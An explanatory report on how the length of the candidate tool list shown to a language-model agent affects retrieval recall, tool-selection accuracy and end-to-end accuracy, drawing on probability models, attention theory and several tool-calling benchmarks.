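# How many tools to show a language model: recall, selection accuracy and the length of the candidate list

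## How an agent is shown its tools and how its choice is scored

A large language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up a train, send an invoice or query a database. Tool calling is the usual way to connect the two. A developer describes some functions in the model's prompt. The model writes the name of one function with values for its arguments, and the surrounding program runs that function and adds the result to the prompt. An agent is a model that repeats these steps until it finishes a task. A tool is any function that a model can call this way; "function" and "API" mean the same thing here.

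The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard servers use to offer tools to agents. Developers published on the order of 10,000 MCP servers within 13 months, according to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes the gateway Alibaba Cloud uses to connect agents to tools.

Large tool catalogues do not fit into a prompt because each model can read only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, which has room for 200,000 tokens, could hold the descriptions of only 125 of Alibaba's tools, while a single Alibaba security product has more than 900. Many systems therefore use a retriever, which ranks the catalogue for each request and passes a shortlist to the model. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also gives the model more wrong tools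 to choose from.

### From the request to the result

Suppose a user writes: "A triangular sail has a base of 4 metres and stands 6 metres high. How much cloth is in it?" The agent's catalogue holds 370 functions, and several of them look right. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 functions from a well-known test of tool calling, including `calculate_area`, `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. Suppose the first takes the length and width of a rectangle, the second takes the three sides of a triangle, and the third takes a base and a height. Only `calculate_triangle_area` then fits the sail.

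Before any request arrives, the agent's program fetches the tool definitions from each MCP server and stores them. When the user's question comes in, the retriever scores all 370 definitions against it and sorts them. Suppose the first five are `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area`, `calculate_area`, `calculate_perimeter` and `convert_length`. The retriever passes the first k tools to the model as the candidate list. With k = 1, the list leaves out the function the model needs. With k = 5, the list includes that function and four distractors (listed tools that are wrong for the request). Two of these are close rivals, whose descriptions resemble that of the right tool.

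The program then puts the k definitions into the prompt with the user's question. A definition consists of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments:

```
{
  "name": "calculate_triangle_area",
  "description": "Compute the area of a triangle from its base and height.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "base":   {"type": "number", "description": "Length of the base"},
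      "height": {"type": "number", "description": "Height above the base"}
    },
    "required": ["base", "height"]
  }
}
```

A correct call names this function and gives 4 for the base and 6 for the height. The program parses the call, may ask the user for permission, and sends it to the server, which returns 12. The program adds that number to the prompt, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. If the model had picked `calc_area_triangle`, it would have had to make up side lengths. It could also have made a no-call error by calling no tool even though the right one was available.

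The definition above is about a hundred tokens long, and real ones tend to be longer. Repantis and colleagues assume roughly 200 tokens per tool, so a list of 100 tools takes up 20,000 tokens before the question. In *AgentWeave*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2026) showed a small model 16 tools on each of 48 tasks and counted 124,821 input tokens, or about 2,600 per task. Schemas for cloud operations are much longer. For 120 of Alibaba's networking tools, Li and colleagues measured more than 56,000 tokens on the model that used the fewest and more than 166,000 on others, or about 470 to 1,400 tokens per tool. In their tests of agents on cloud tasks, a list of 15 tools used about 21,000 tokens on average, compared with 506,000 for all 372 tools.

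### Keyword search and embedding search

The standard keyword method is BM25. It gives a tool description d a score for a request by adding up a contribution from every word w that the two share:

```
score(d) = sum over w of  idf(w) × f × (a + 1) / (f + a × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))
```

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the description, L is the description's length, Lavg is the average length in the catalogue, and a and b are constants that the developer sets. The factor idf(w) is large for words that few descriptions contain, so "triangle" counts for far more than "the". A second occurrence of a word adds less than the first, and a match in a long description adds less than one in a short description. BM25 is fast and works very well for exact names and identifiers, but it does not account for meaning. Almost the only informative word that the question about the sail shares with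 the right definition is "base", which also appears in the definition of a function that converts numbers from one base to another.

Embedding search compares meanings instead. An encoder, a small language model, turns each tool's description into a long list of numbers (a vector), with similar meanings producing vectors that lie close together. The retriever also encodes the request and ranks the tools by how close their vectors are to the request's. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, trained such an encoder on pairs of requests and relevant APIs, with other APIs as negative examples. It scored 84.9 out of 100, against 17.0 for BM25, on a measure that rewards ranking relevant APIs near the top of the first five results. An encoder would probably place the sail request close to all the area functions, but it may do little to separate those functions from one another because their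 descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

The advantage Qin and colleagues found does not hold for every catalogue. Li and colleagues tried their trained retriever on 3,616 Alibaba tools, where it placed the right tool in the top 15 for 78.6% of requests. General-purpose embeddings did so for 83.1% and BM25 for 67.7%. Merging an embedding ranking with a BM25 ranking raised the figure to 98.2%, because embeddings matched paraphrases and BM25 matched product and parameter names. The necessary list length therefore depends heavily on the ranking method.

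### Four scores on ten requests

When an agent fails, Repantis and colleagues ask separately whether the system presented the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call worked. Research on list length mostly concerns the first two questions. The invented requests below show how the usual scores are calculated. Each rank is a tool's position in the retriever's ordering of the whole catalogue, and the model sees the top five tools.

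| No. | Request | Tool needed | Rank | Model's call with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloth in the triangular sail | `calculate_triangle_area` | 2 | `calc_area_triangle` (wrong) |
| 2 | Area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 | `calc_area_triangle` | 1 | right |
| 3 | Floor space of a 5 by 8 metre room | `calculate_area` | 3 | right |
| 4 | 70 miles in kilometres | `convert_length` | 1 | right |
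| 5 | Fencing for a square garden | `calculate_perimeter` | 1 | right |
| 6 | Monthly payment on a loan | `loan_payment` | 4 | none (no-call error) |
| 7 | Chance of six heads in ten tosses | `calc_binomial_probability` | 7 | another tool (right one not listed) |
| 8 | Days until an invoice falls due | `date_difference` | 12 | none (right one not listed) |
| 9 | Area of a roof, and its price in euros | `calculate_area`, `convert_currency` | 1 and 4 | both right |
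| 10 | Tomorrow's weather, sent by email | `get_forecast`, `send_email` | 2 and 9 | only the forecast |

- Recall at k is the share of requests whose right tool is among the k candidates. It applies to requests that need one tool, here numbers 1 to 8. Six of those eight tools rank fifth or better, so recall at 5 is 75%.
- Selection accuracy is the share of requests on which the model picks the right tool, counted only where that tool was in the list. The model got four of the six right, or 67%.
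- End-to-end accuracy is the share of all requests on which the retriever lists the right tool and the model picks it. That happened on four of eight, or 50%, which is recall times selection accuracy.
- Completeness at k is the share of requests for which every needed tool is among the k candidates. Requests 1 to 6 and number 9 pass and number 10 fails for want of `send_email`, so completeness at 5 over the whole table is 70%.

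With five tools always listed, Repantis and colleagues measured a recall of 84.2% and a selection accuracy of 87.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Multiplying the two gives an end-to-end accuracy of 73.3%.

When requests need several tools, researchers usually report recall as the average share of needed tools that made the list, which can be much higher than completeness. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) introduced ToolRet, a test of retrievers with 7,600 search tasks over 43,000 tools. On its *Tool-Retrieval benchmark leaderboard*, one ranking model has a recall at 10 of 56.9% and a completeness at 10 of 44.9%.

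If the ranking stays fixed, recall at k, the share of requests whose right tool is among the top k, cannot fall as k grows. The list of six is the list of five with one more tool at the end, so it still includes every right tool that was in the shorter list. In the table, recall rises from 37.5% at k = 1 to 62.5% at 3, 75% at 5 and 87.5% at 10, and it must reach 100% once the list includes the whole catalogue. Completeness behaves the same way, because a request is complete once the list includes the lowest-ranked tool it needs.

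Selection accuracy carries no such guarantee. At k = 1 it covers only requests 2, 4 and 5, for which the retriever ranked the right tool first. The model scores 100% if it calls the single tool it sees each time. At k = 5 the score also covers requests 1, 3 and 6, and it drops to 67%. The model still gets 2, 4 and 5 right, so the whole drop comes from the requests added when the list grew. Any study that reports falling selection accuracy needs checking for this effect.

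Scoring rules also differ. Repantis and colleagues required the model to choose exactly one tool, so it could not make the error of calling none. A study that lets the model decline will count such errors, and its selection accuracy may be lower for that reason alone.

### Catalogue size, list length and prompt length

"The number of tools" can mean the size of the catalogue (N) or the length of the candidate list (k), and people often use it loosely to mean the length of the prompt in tokens. Each strains a different part of the system.

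A larger catalogue makes the search harder because more descriptions could rank near the top, but the model sees only the tools that make the list. Li and colleagues measured recall for 3,616 tools with the list kept at 15 throughout. Their figures are good evidence about retrievers, but they don't show that a model can choose accurately from 3,616 options.

The list length, k, is the number of tools the model has to tell apart. Prompt length depends on k, but also on how long the tool definitions are and on the model's tokenizer. The same 120 networking tools took nearly three times as many tokens on some models as on another. A long conversation also lengthens the prompt without changing k.

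Without a retriever, k equals N, and every added tool raises all of these sizes at once. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the extra options, the extra text, or new tools that happen to resemble the right one.

### What the main test sets contain

Three test sets recur in this research, but none was designed to find out how long the list of tools should be. *Retrieval Models Aren’t Tool-Savvy* criticizes most tool-use benchmarks for giving the model a small set of relevant tools that people picked in advance for each task. This skips the search and keeps the list short.

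The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the source of the 370 pooled functions, pairs requests with function definitions. Its third version has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe its main scoring method, which parses the model's call into a syntax tree and checks its structure without running it. The score covers the arguments as well as the choice of tool. BFCL often offers only a few functions per request, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would handle a list of fifty. Repantis and colleagues therefore had to pool the functions to get a catalogue worth searching. Their scoring accepts only one function in the pool as correct, so a model that chose a near-duplicate capable of doing the job would lose the point.

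ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues built, is much larger, with 16,464 APIs from a commercial marketplace grouped into 3,451 packages, which they call tools. ChatGPT wrote the requests after reading a few sampled APIs at a time. In the main tests, each model received the APIs from which its request had been written, which were labelled as the correct set, so search played no part. In one variant, Qin and colleagues' own model received the retriever's top five APIs instead and completed 67.3% of tasks, against 66.7% with the labelled set. They explain that the retriever sometimes found APIs that did the job better than the labelled ones. A tool counted as a distractor may therefore be a suitable choice.

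Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, started from 390 ChatGPT plugins and merged or split those with overlapping functions. The resulting benchmark has 195 tools and 21,127 requests. One test lists the right tool with the tools most similar to it. Another leaves out the right tool to check whether the model selects none of the listed tools.

MetaTool also compares lists of different lengths, but the requests change along with the list. With the 5, 10 and 15 most popular tools listed, ChatGPT picked correctly on 88.9%, 77.4% and 75.1% of requests, and Huang and colleagues conclude that models handle long texts poorly. But they drew 20 requests for each listed tool, so the three lists were tested on 100, 200 and 300 requests. The ten-tool list added both ResearchFinder and ResearchHelper, along with requests for each, and those requests may be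 harder to get right regardless of list length. A clean test would have repeated the first 100 requests with the longer lists.

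## What probability theory predicts when the list grows

End-to-end accuracy is recall times selection accuracy, so a longer list raises it if recall rises by a larger factor than selection accuracy falls. If recall goes from 80% to 95%, for example, selection accuracy can drop from 90% to about 76% before end-to-end accuracy falls. The product is enough for choosing a list length, but it can't explain why selection accuracy fell. The model may have started to fail on requests it used to get right, or the requests whose correct tool appears only on the longer list may be harder, as they were in the table of ten requests.

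### Counting the requests that change

Suppose a researcher runs the same requests twice, first with a short list and then with a longer one from the same ranking. The number of correct picks can change in three ways:

- A request is *gained* if its right tool appears only in the longer list and the model picks it.
- A request is *lost* if the model picked the right tool from the short list and fails to pick it from the longer one.
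- A request is *recovered* if its right tool was in both lists and the model picks it only from the longer one.

Every other request has the same result both times, so:

```
change in correct picks = gained − lost + recovered
```

The table below applies this to 100 invented requests and a list that grows from 5 tools to 20. The 5-tool list contains the right tool for 80 requests, and the 20-tool list contains it for 95. The two columns show different ways of reaching the same totals.

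| | Newly listed requests are harder | Old requests get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with 5 tools | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Gained | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Lost | 0 | 9 |
| Recovered | 0 | 2 |
| Correct with 20 tools, original 80 requests | 72 | 65 |
| Correct with 20 tools, all listed requests | 78 of 95 | 78 of 95 |
| Selection accuracy | 90% → 82% | 90% → 82% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 72% → 78% | 72% → 78% |

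In the left column, the model does no worse on any request. Selection accuracy still falls by eight points, because the model picks correctly on only 6 of the 15 newly listed requests. This change in the score, caused by a change in the mix of requests, is the composition effect. In the right column, the longer list does harm, because the model now fails on nine requests that it got right before.

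Requests whose right tool appears only in the longer list are likely to be harder, because whatever pushed that tool down the ranking can also mislead the model. The request may be vague. Li and colleagues found that some of Alibaba's users send little more than the ID of a cloud resource, which gives a retriever almost nothing to match and probably doesn't help the model much either. Or the catalogue may contain many similar tools, which rank above the right one and which the model may then confuse with it.

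Recall, selection accuracy and end-to-end accuracy are identical in the two columns, so these totals alone can't distinguish the two cases, but they do limit the possibilities. Between 0 and 15 of the newly listed requests could have been correct, so lost minus recovered must lie between −6 and 9. If end-to-end accuracy falls as the list grows, the model must have lost more requests than it gained and recovered combined. Unlike a fall in selection accuracy, a fall in end-to-end accuracy is therefore evidence of harm. The cleanest test is to score the same requests at every list length, using only those whose right tool was already in the shortest list.

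Zhang (2026) describes the general form of this problem in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of evaluations of tools and skills (packaged instructions that an agent chooses by their descriptions). A comparison can be biased if researchers select its cases by something that the treatment affects. In one invented example, an add-on has no effect and half of all runs succeed, but the agent happens to use the add-on only in runs that succeed. Counting only those runs raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. With tool lists, the treatment is the extra length, and it affects which requests are scored.

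Chance also adds to the count of lost requests. Language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce a right call on one run and a wrong call on the next. If a model succeeds half the time with either list and the runs are independent, Zhang calculates that a single pair of runs will show 25% of requests going from right to wrong. With three runs per list, the longer list would still appear worse on about 34% of requests. Running the short list twice provides a baseline by showing how many requests flip when the list stays the same. Chance losses and chance recoveries cancel out on average, so lost minus recovered is a safer measure of harm than lost alone.

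### If the rivals were a random draw

Predicting errors, rather than sorting them after they happen, requires a model of how a wrong tool comes to beat the right one. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2018), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, developed a simple model for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. They wanted to know, for example, how well a face recognition system tested on a few hundred people would do on thousands. They assumed that the classifier scores each label separately and picks the one with the highest score, and that the labels are a random sample from a large population.

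The same reasoning carries over to tools. For a given request, let U be the share of all possible rivals that the right tool outscores. A list of k tools contains the right one and k − 1 rivals. The right tool has to outscore every one of them, and because they are independent draws, the chance of that is U multiplied by itself k − 1 times. Averaging over requests gives the accuracy:

```
accuracy with k tools = average over requests of U^(k − 1)
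```

With two tools, accuracy is the average of U. If the right tool scored no better than a random one, U would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the formula would give 1/k, the accuracy of blind guessing. A chance-corrected metric treats that accuracy as zero.

In a hypothetical uniform catalogue, the right tool outscores 99% of rivals on every request. In a hypothetical mixed catalogue, it outscores 99.9% of rivals on nine requests out of ten, but only 90% on the tenth.

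| Tools in the list | Accuracy, uniform catalogue | Accuracy, mixed catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Both catalogues score 0.96 with five tools, so a five-tool test can't distinguish them, but with fifty tools their scores differ by 25 points. Even if every assumption behind the formula holds, an accuracy of 0.96 with five tools is compatible with anything from about 0.61 to 0.96 with fifty. Accuracy falls to about 0.61 if all requests are equally hard. It stays at 0.96 if the right tool beats every rival on 96% of requests and loses to every rival on the rest, because extra rivals then make no difference.

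Accuracy on the mixed catalogue declines more slowly because, by fifty tools, the model already gets fewer than 1% of the hard requests right, and each new competing tool only slightly affects the easy ones. A mixture of easy and hard requests can therefore produce a curve that drops early and then levels off, so that shape alone doesn't show that the model has learned to cope with long lists.

Zheng and colleagues found that adding characters from the Telugu script reduced accuracy much more for some classifiers than for others. Going from 100 characters to 400, a deep neural network fell from 99.1% to 98.6%, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, fell from 84.9% to 71.1%, and a support vector machine fell from 75.8% to 54.5%. These results were difficult to predict from a small test. Using only 20 characters, their main prediction method estimated that logistic regression would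 reach 88.2% on 400, which was 17 points too high. An older method predicted 49.0% for the neural network, about half its true accuracy.

The theory requires a classifier to score each label separately, and none of these classifiers does. Their face recognition system does, because it compares a new photo with one stored photo of each person. From tests on 400 people, the best method predicted accuracy on 1,672 people with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. Such predictions need the score of every option, or at least the order in which the options rank. A language model that just writes the name of a tool provides neither, so a researcher usually has to run it again at each list length.

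Testing on a random sample can also mislead researchers about which of two systems is better. To save time, recommender researchers often rank the relevant product against a small random sample instead of the full catalogue. Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* gives an invented example with 10,000 products and five test cases. On the full catalogue, one recommender ranks the relevant product 100th every time. Another ranks it 2nd once and 212th or lower in the other four cases, so it is better at getting the product into the top ten. Against 99 random products, however, the first recommender gets the product into the top ten every time and the second only 57% of the time.

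The reversal follows from the same arithmetic as the formula for tools. A product that ranks 100th out of 10,000 outscores 99% of the other products, so a random sample of 99 will contain only about one that beats it. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), even a product that ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a more than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when ranked against 100 random products.

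Experiments that fill a tool list at random have the same weakness. They measure how well the model picks the right tool from among typical tools in the catalogue, while a retriever selects the tools that most resemble the right one.

### Why retrieved lists should behave differently

A retriever passes on the tools with the highest scores, so the wrong tools that the model is most likely to choose tend to come early in the list. For the question about the triangular sail, the other area functions will probably be among the first few tools. Around the fiftieth tool, the additions may be functions for loans and dates, which the model is unlikely to choose. Each added tool should therefore do less harm to selection accuracy than the one before.

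The faster the rivals weaken, the less accuracy falls as the list grows. Suppose the right tool is already in the list and the strongest rival would beat it on 5% of requests, the second on half as many, the third on a third as many, and so on, with each rival's successes independent of the others'. Accuracy is then about 0.90 with four rivals and 0.80 with 49. If each rival instead beats the right tool half as often as the rival before it, accuracy falls only from 0.91 to 0.90. In the first example, someone who saw the accuracy of 0.90 with four rivals and assumed that all later rivals would be as strong as those four would predict 0.27 with 49.

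The same ordering makes a request hard when its right tool appears only in the longer list. When the list grows from 10 tools to 20, a right tool ranked 12th is added, but the retriever scored eleven other tools as better matches for the request. Requests whose right tool was already listed gain mostly weak alternatives. On this reasoning, much of any fall in selection accuracy should come from the composition effect.

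That prediction could fail if the retriever and the model rank the tools differently. A keyword search for the sail question might place the number-base converter near the top and an area function with different wording far down, even if the model could easily choose that function by mistake. The function would then enter the list only when the list grows long.

Language models also break the assumption that each option gets a separate score. Zheng and colleagues list multilayer neural networks among the classifiers that don't meet it, and a language model is one such network. It reads all the definitions together, so one definition can change how it interprets another. In the formula, an extra rival can only turn a right pick into a wrong one, but a new definition in a real list might help by drawing attention to a difference in arguments that the model had overlooked.

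A near-duplicate of a wrong tool already on the list adds less risk than an independent wrong tool of the same strength. If the right tool outscores one area function, for example, it will probably outscore a near-copy of it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that many real sets of labels come in families and suggest modelling them as a hierarchy instead of a random sample.

### Does a longer prompt spread attention too thin?

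So far, this report has considered only errors in which an extra tool looks like a better answer than the correct one. Some researchers think a longer list is also harmful in itself. Li and colleagues attribute falling selection accuracy to extra candidates that "dilute the LLM's attention". They don't test whether accuracy fell because the requests whose correct tool appears only in the longer list were harder, but there is a mathematical argument for their explanation.

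Attention is the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its prompt. Each layer of the model has several attention heads. A head gives every token a score for how relevant it is to the token the model is currently processing, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

```
weight of token i = exp(score of i / θ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / θ)
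```

Here θ is a positive constant called the temperature. The head's output is the weighted average of the information from all the tokens. The weights always add up to one, so if one token gets more weight, the others must get less.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no token can keep a large weight indefinitely as the input grows, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Let the highest possible score be M and the lowest m, with n tokens in the prompt. The top of the fraction is at most exp(M / θ). The bottom is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m / θ). It follows that:

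```
largest weight ≤ exp((M − m) / θ) / n
```

Doubling the number of tokens halves this ceiling. Veličković and colleagues show that the scores in a Transformer, the standard design for language models, do stay within fixed limits, because its vocabulary is finite and its layers are continuous functions. Every head that reads the whole prompt must therefore spread its attention thinly as the prompt grows.

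The ceiling grows exponentially with the spread, M − m, so it may not limit a head until the prompt is very long. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads and averaged 5.69. With θ set to 1, a head with the average spread can give a single token at most 30% of its attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is about five tools at 200 tokens each. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, or a hundred such tools, the ceiling is 1.5%. For the head with the widest spread, the ceiling stays above 100%, and so has no effect, until the prompt passes 2.6 million tokens.

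Even the limit for the average head is less strict than it seems, because a tool's definition contains many tokens and their weights add up. If all definitions are equally long and the prompt contains nothing else, a head with a spread of 5.69 could give the right tool up to 99% of its attention in a list of 5, 86% in a list of 50 and 45% in a list of 370. Real heads may fall well short of these limits, but the theorem alone can't explain a drop in accuracy between 5 tools and 50.

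Veličković and colleagues also trained a tiny network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Training sets had at most 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16 items, 81.3% on 256 and 53.8% on 1,024. On 16,384 items it scored 12.4%, little better than guessing. The head's attention was concentrated on the largest item in small sets but spread to the others as the sets grew.

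The experiment shows that attention can spread out as accuracy falls, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the drop in accuracy. The items' values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest values were also closer together in larger sets. The average gap between the two largest is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. Lowering the temperature to sharpen the head's attention, without retraining, raised accuracy by at most about four points at any size. Much of the loss may have come from the smaller gaps, or the adjustment, which Veličković and colleagues call ad hoc, may simply have been weak.

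For a simple classifier with one attention head, they prove that spreading attention must eventually cause errors. If a single item differs from all the others, and there are enough others, its weight becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. They sketch a similar argument for full Transformers, but it is much harder to predict when errors would begin there, because Transformers have connections that carry each token's information past the attention step, and later layers can widen the spread of scores again. The proof gives no list length at which a model should start choosing the wrong tool.

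A smaller weight also needn't change the choice, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. This includes the final step, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the first token of the right tool's name has the highest score, adding weaker alternatives lowers its probability, but it remains the most probable token. A system that always takes the most probable token would make the same call as before, while one that samples would make more mistakes.

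Unlike the others, the attention argument predicts that the harm depends on the number of tokens, whatever they contain. Fifteen tools with definitions of 1,400 tokens each, the length Li and colleagues measured for some cloud tools, should then do about as much harm as a hundred tools with 200-token definitions. A long conversation before the request should also make the model worse at choosing a tool, even if the list stays the same.

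## Experiments that add unrelated tools to the list

The simplest way to test whether a longer list lowers a model's accuracy is to leave out the retriever. A researcher takes requests with a known correct tool, puts that tool in every list and fills the rest with random tools. Recall is then 100% at every length, which rules out the composition effect, so any fall in accuracy on the same requests comes from the added tools.

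The requests have to stay the same as the list grows. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to call tools, keeps the right tools in lists of every size but skips any request whose prompt would exceed 32,768 tokens. The longest lists may therefore be tested on a different mix of requests from the short ones.

Adding random tools also makes selection only slightly harder. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, selection accuracy was 94.5% with only the right tool listed, 93.5% with four random tools added, and 69.75% with the four most similar tools added instead.

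### From 49 tools to 741

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at IBM with 858 requests from BFCL. They pooled the benchmark's functions and added random ones to each list until it reached a set length. The shortest lists took up 8,192 tokens and held 49 tools on average. The longer ones held 102, 207, 417 and 741 tools, and the longest took up 120,000 tokens. At each length, they placed the right tool at five positions, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way down the list. To save money, they tested GPT-4o at only three lengths and three positions.

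They report drops of roughly 7% to 85%, leaving out Mistral-large, which failed completely. Those percentages are hard to use because the ones in their tables don't follow from the accuracies printed beside them, so the table below gives the accuracies instead. The first two columns of figures compare list lengths when the right tool is a tenth of the way down, and the last compares positions in the longest list.

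| Model | Written requests, highest and lowest by length | Real users' requests, highest and lowest by length | Written requests, 741 tools, range by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94%, 83% | 81%, 60% | 74–83% |
| QwQ-32B | 91%, 45% | 79%, 34% | 14–45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92%, 28% | 72%, 13% | 28–71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93%, 22% | 73%, 7% | 19–32% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92%, 12% | 74%, 14% | 12–57% |
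| Granite 3.1 8B | 81%, 9% | 50%, 2% | 8–18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86%, 9% | 64%, 6% | 9–17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92%, 2% | 76%, 1% | 2–40% |
| Mistral-large | 94%, 0% | 78%, 0% | – |

(The position scores printed for Mistral-large, 28% to 53%, conflict with its zero, so the table omits them.)

The clear declines came with 417 and 741 tools, except for GPT-4o on real users' requests. GPT-4o scored at least 65% on those requests at every position in the longest list, so its low of 60% must have come from a shorter list.

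BFCL's scoring checks the format of the call and its arguments as well as the choice of function, so these falls don't reflect selection accuracy alone. Kate and colleagues found that the models that did badly often wrote calls the parser couldn't read. When better models failed, they usually got the format right but named the wrong function or gave it the wrong arguments. At the longest setting, Mistral-large often stopped calling functions altogether. When a request needed the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote out more than a hundred subtractions. Its prompts ran to over 127,000 tokens, close to its context limit, so its collapse may have more to do with that limit than with choosing among tools.

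The randomly added tools weren't all unrelated, either. Kate and colleagues removed duplicate functions only if they shared a name, which would leave in groups of similar functions, such as the area functions from the sail example. A list of 741 tools is likely to include several such groups.

### From 10 tools to 2,000

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the same 500 requests with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools from MCP servers. The requests were meant to sound like real people. GPT-4o-mini wrote them in the style of five kinds of user, from novices who describe a problem to experts who name the tool, and GPT-4o rejected the unconvincing ones.

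| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

Here, lengthening the list lowers selection accuracy by about ten points on requests that the models mostly got right with a short list. Laddha and colleagues call Claude the most stable of the three, but a one-point difference between the declines is too small to support a ranking.

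With much longer lists, Gemini scored 87.4% with 500 tools, almost the same as with 100, and 65% with 2,000. If every request were equally hard, the formula for random rivals implies that accuracy would fall from 98.4% with ten tools to 84% with 100, 41% with 500 and 3% with 2,000. The much slower decline suggests a mixture of easy and hard requests. Some choices marked wrong may also have been acceptable. The catalogue has about 2,800 tools, so a list of 2,000 probably includes many that could serve a vaguely worded request, but only one counts as right.

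Laddha and colleagues also tried retrieval, giving Gemini the ten top-ranked tools out of 2,000. BM25 listed the right tool for 61.1% of requests, and Gemini's end-to-end accuracy was 59%, so its selection accuracy was about 97%. With another keyword method, recall was 75.2% and selection accuracy about 90%. With embeddings, recall was 87.6% and selection accuracy about 87%. Selection accuracy fell by ten points from BM25 to embeddings, although the list always had ten tools. The better retrievers found the right tool for requests that BM25 had missed, and they probably also listed it alongside more similar tools. End-to-end accuracy still rose to 76% with embeddings, 11 points higher than when Gemini was shown all 2,000 tools.

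### The same test on models from 2026

All the models in those two experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones handle lists of around a hundred tools much better. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 31 BFCL requests. They gave each model only the functions it needed in one condition and 128 functions in the other, with the extra ones taken from unrelated subjects. Average accuracy was 2.3 points lower with the longer list.

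With 31 requests, each request counts for 3.2 points, and no model's score changed by more than three requests. Ten models did slightly worse with 128 functions and four did slightly better. Across Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, the gains and losses cancelled out. When the same 14 models called the functions by writing Python code instead, the longer list raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, largely because some older OpenAI models did badly with the short list. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest harm, but its results make a ten-point fall across all the new models unlikely.

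A larger experiment, *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), did find a big loss, but attributed most of it to something other than choosing among tools. It tested 21 setups, each a model with a particular provider and settings, on synthetic office tasks with 8 to 128 tools listed. The list always included the right tools. The added ones closely resembled them, differing in details such as the region they covered, but the prompt explained how to tell which applied. Going from 8 tools to 128 cut the success rate by 17.5 points when the full list stayed in view, and by 12.3 points when the list shrank to the right tools after the model first called one of them.

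Each response had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which for many models included their private reasoning. With 128 tools, some models reasoned for so long that they ran out of tokens before making a call. Of the 411 runs that hit the limit with the long list, 391 ended without a call. The eight setups that never hit the limit changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 points in the runs where the list shrank.

Xu and colleagues then reran the six setups that hit the limit most often, with limits of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The loss from the longer list was 43.7 points at the lower limit and 2.7 at the higher one. An earlier increase to 4,096 tokens had done little for two of these setups, which still ran out on 20% to 25% of tasks with the long list. Across the whole benchmark, the grading program attributed 849 failures to tool selection. The model had made no call in any of them, and 838 had hit the limit.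 A developer who looked only at those labels would have shortened the list or improved the descriptions, but raising the token limit so the model could finish its reasoning was more effective.

The limit doesn't explain all of the losses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points but almost never reached the limit. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 2.8 points when the list shrank after the first correct call but lost 16.7 when the list stayed long, and the rerun with more tokens didn't include the condition in which it stayed long. GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing in either condition, and Claude Opus 5.5 did no worse with 128 tools than with 8.

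Neither of these experiments went beyond 128 tools. In *JTPRO* (2026), which tunes prompts and tool descriptions together, GPT-5 without any tuning picked the right tool 73.0% of the time with 500 tools and 67.7% with 1,000. GPT-5 is more than a year old, though, and the best models may now handle lists of several hundred tools better.

### The figures from RAG-MCP

The most repeated numbers on this subject come from *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which reports that a model picked the right MCP server 13.62% of the time when its prompt described all the servers, 18.20% after a keyword filter and 43.13% with the paper's retriever. The experiment can't show that a shorter list triples accuracy, though people often cite it as proof of that.

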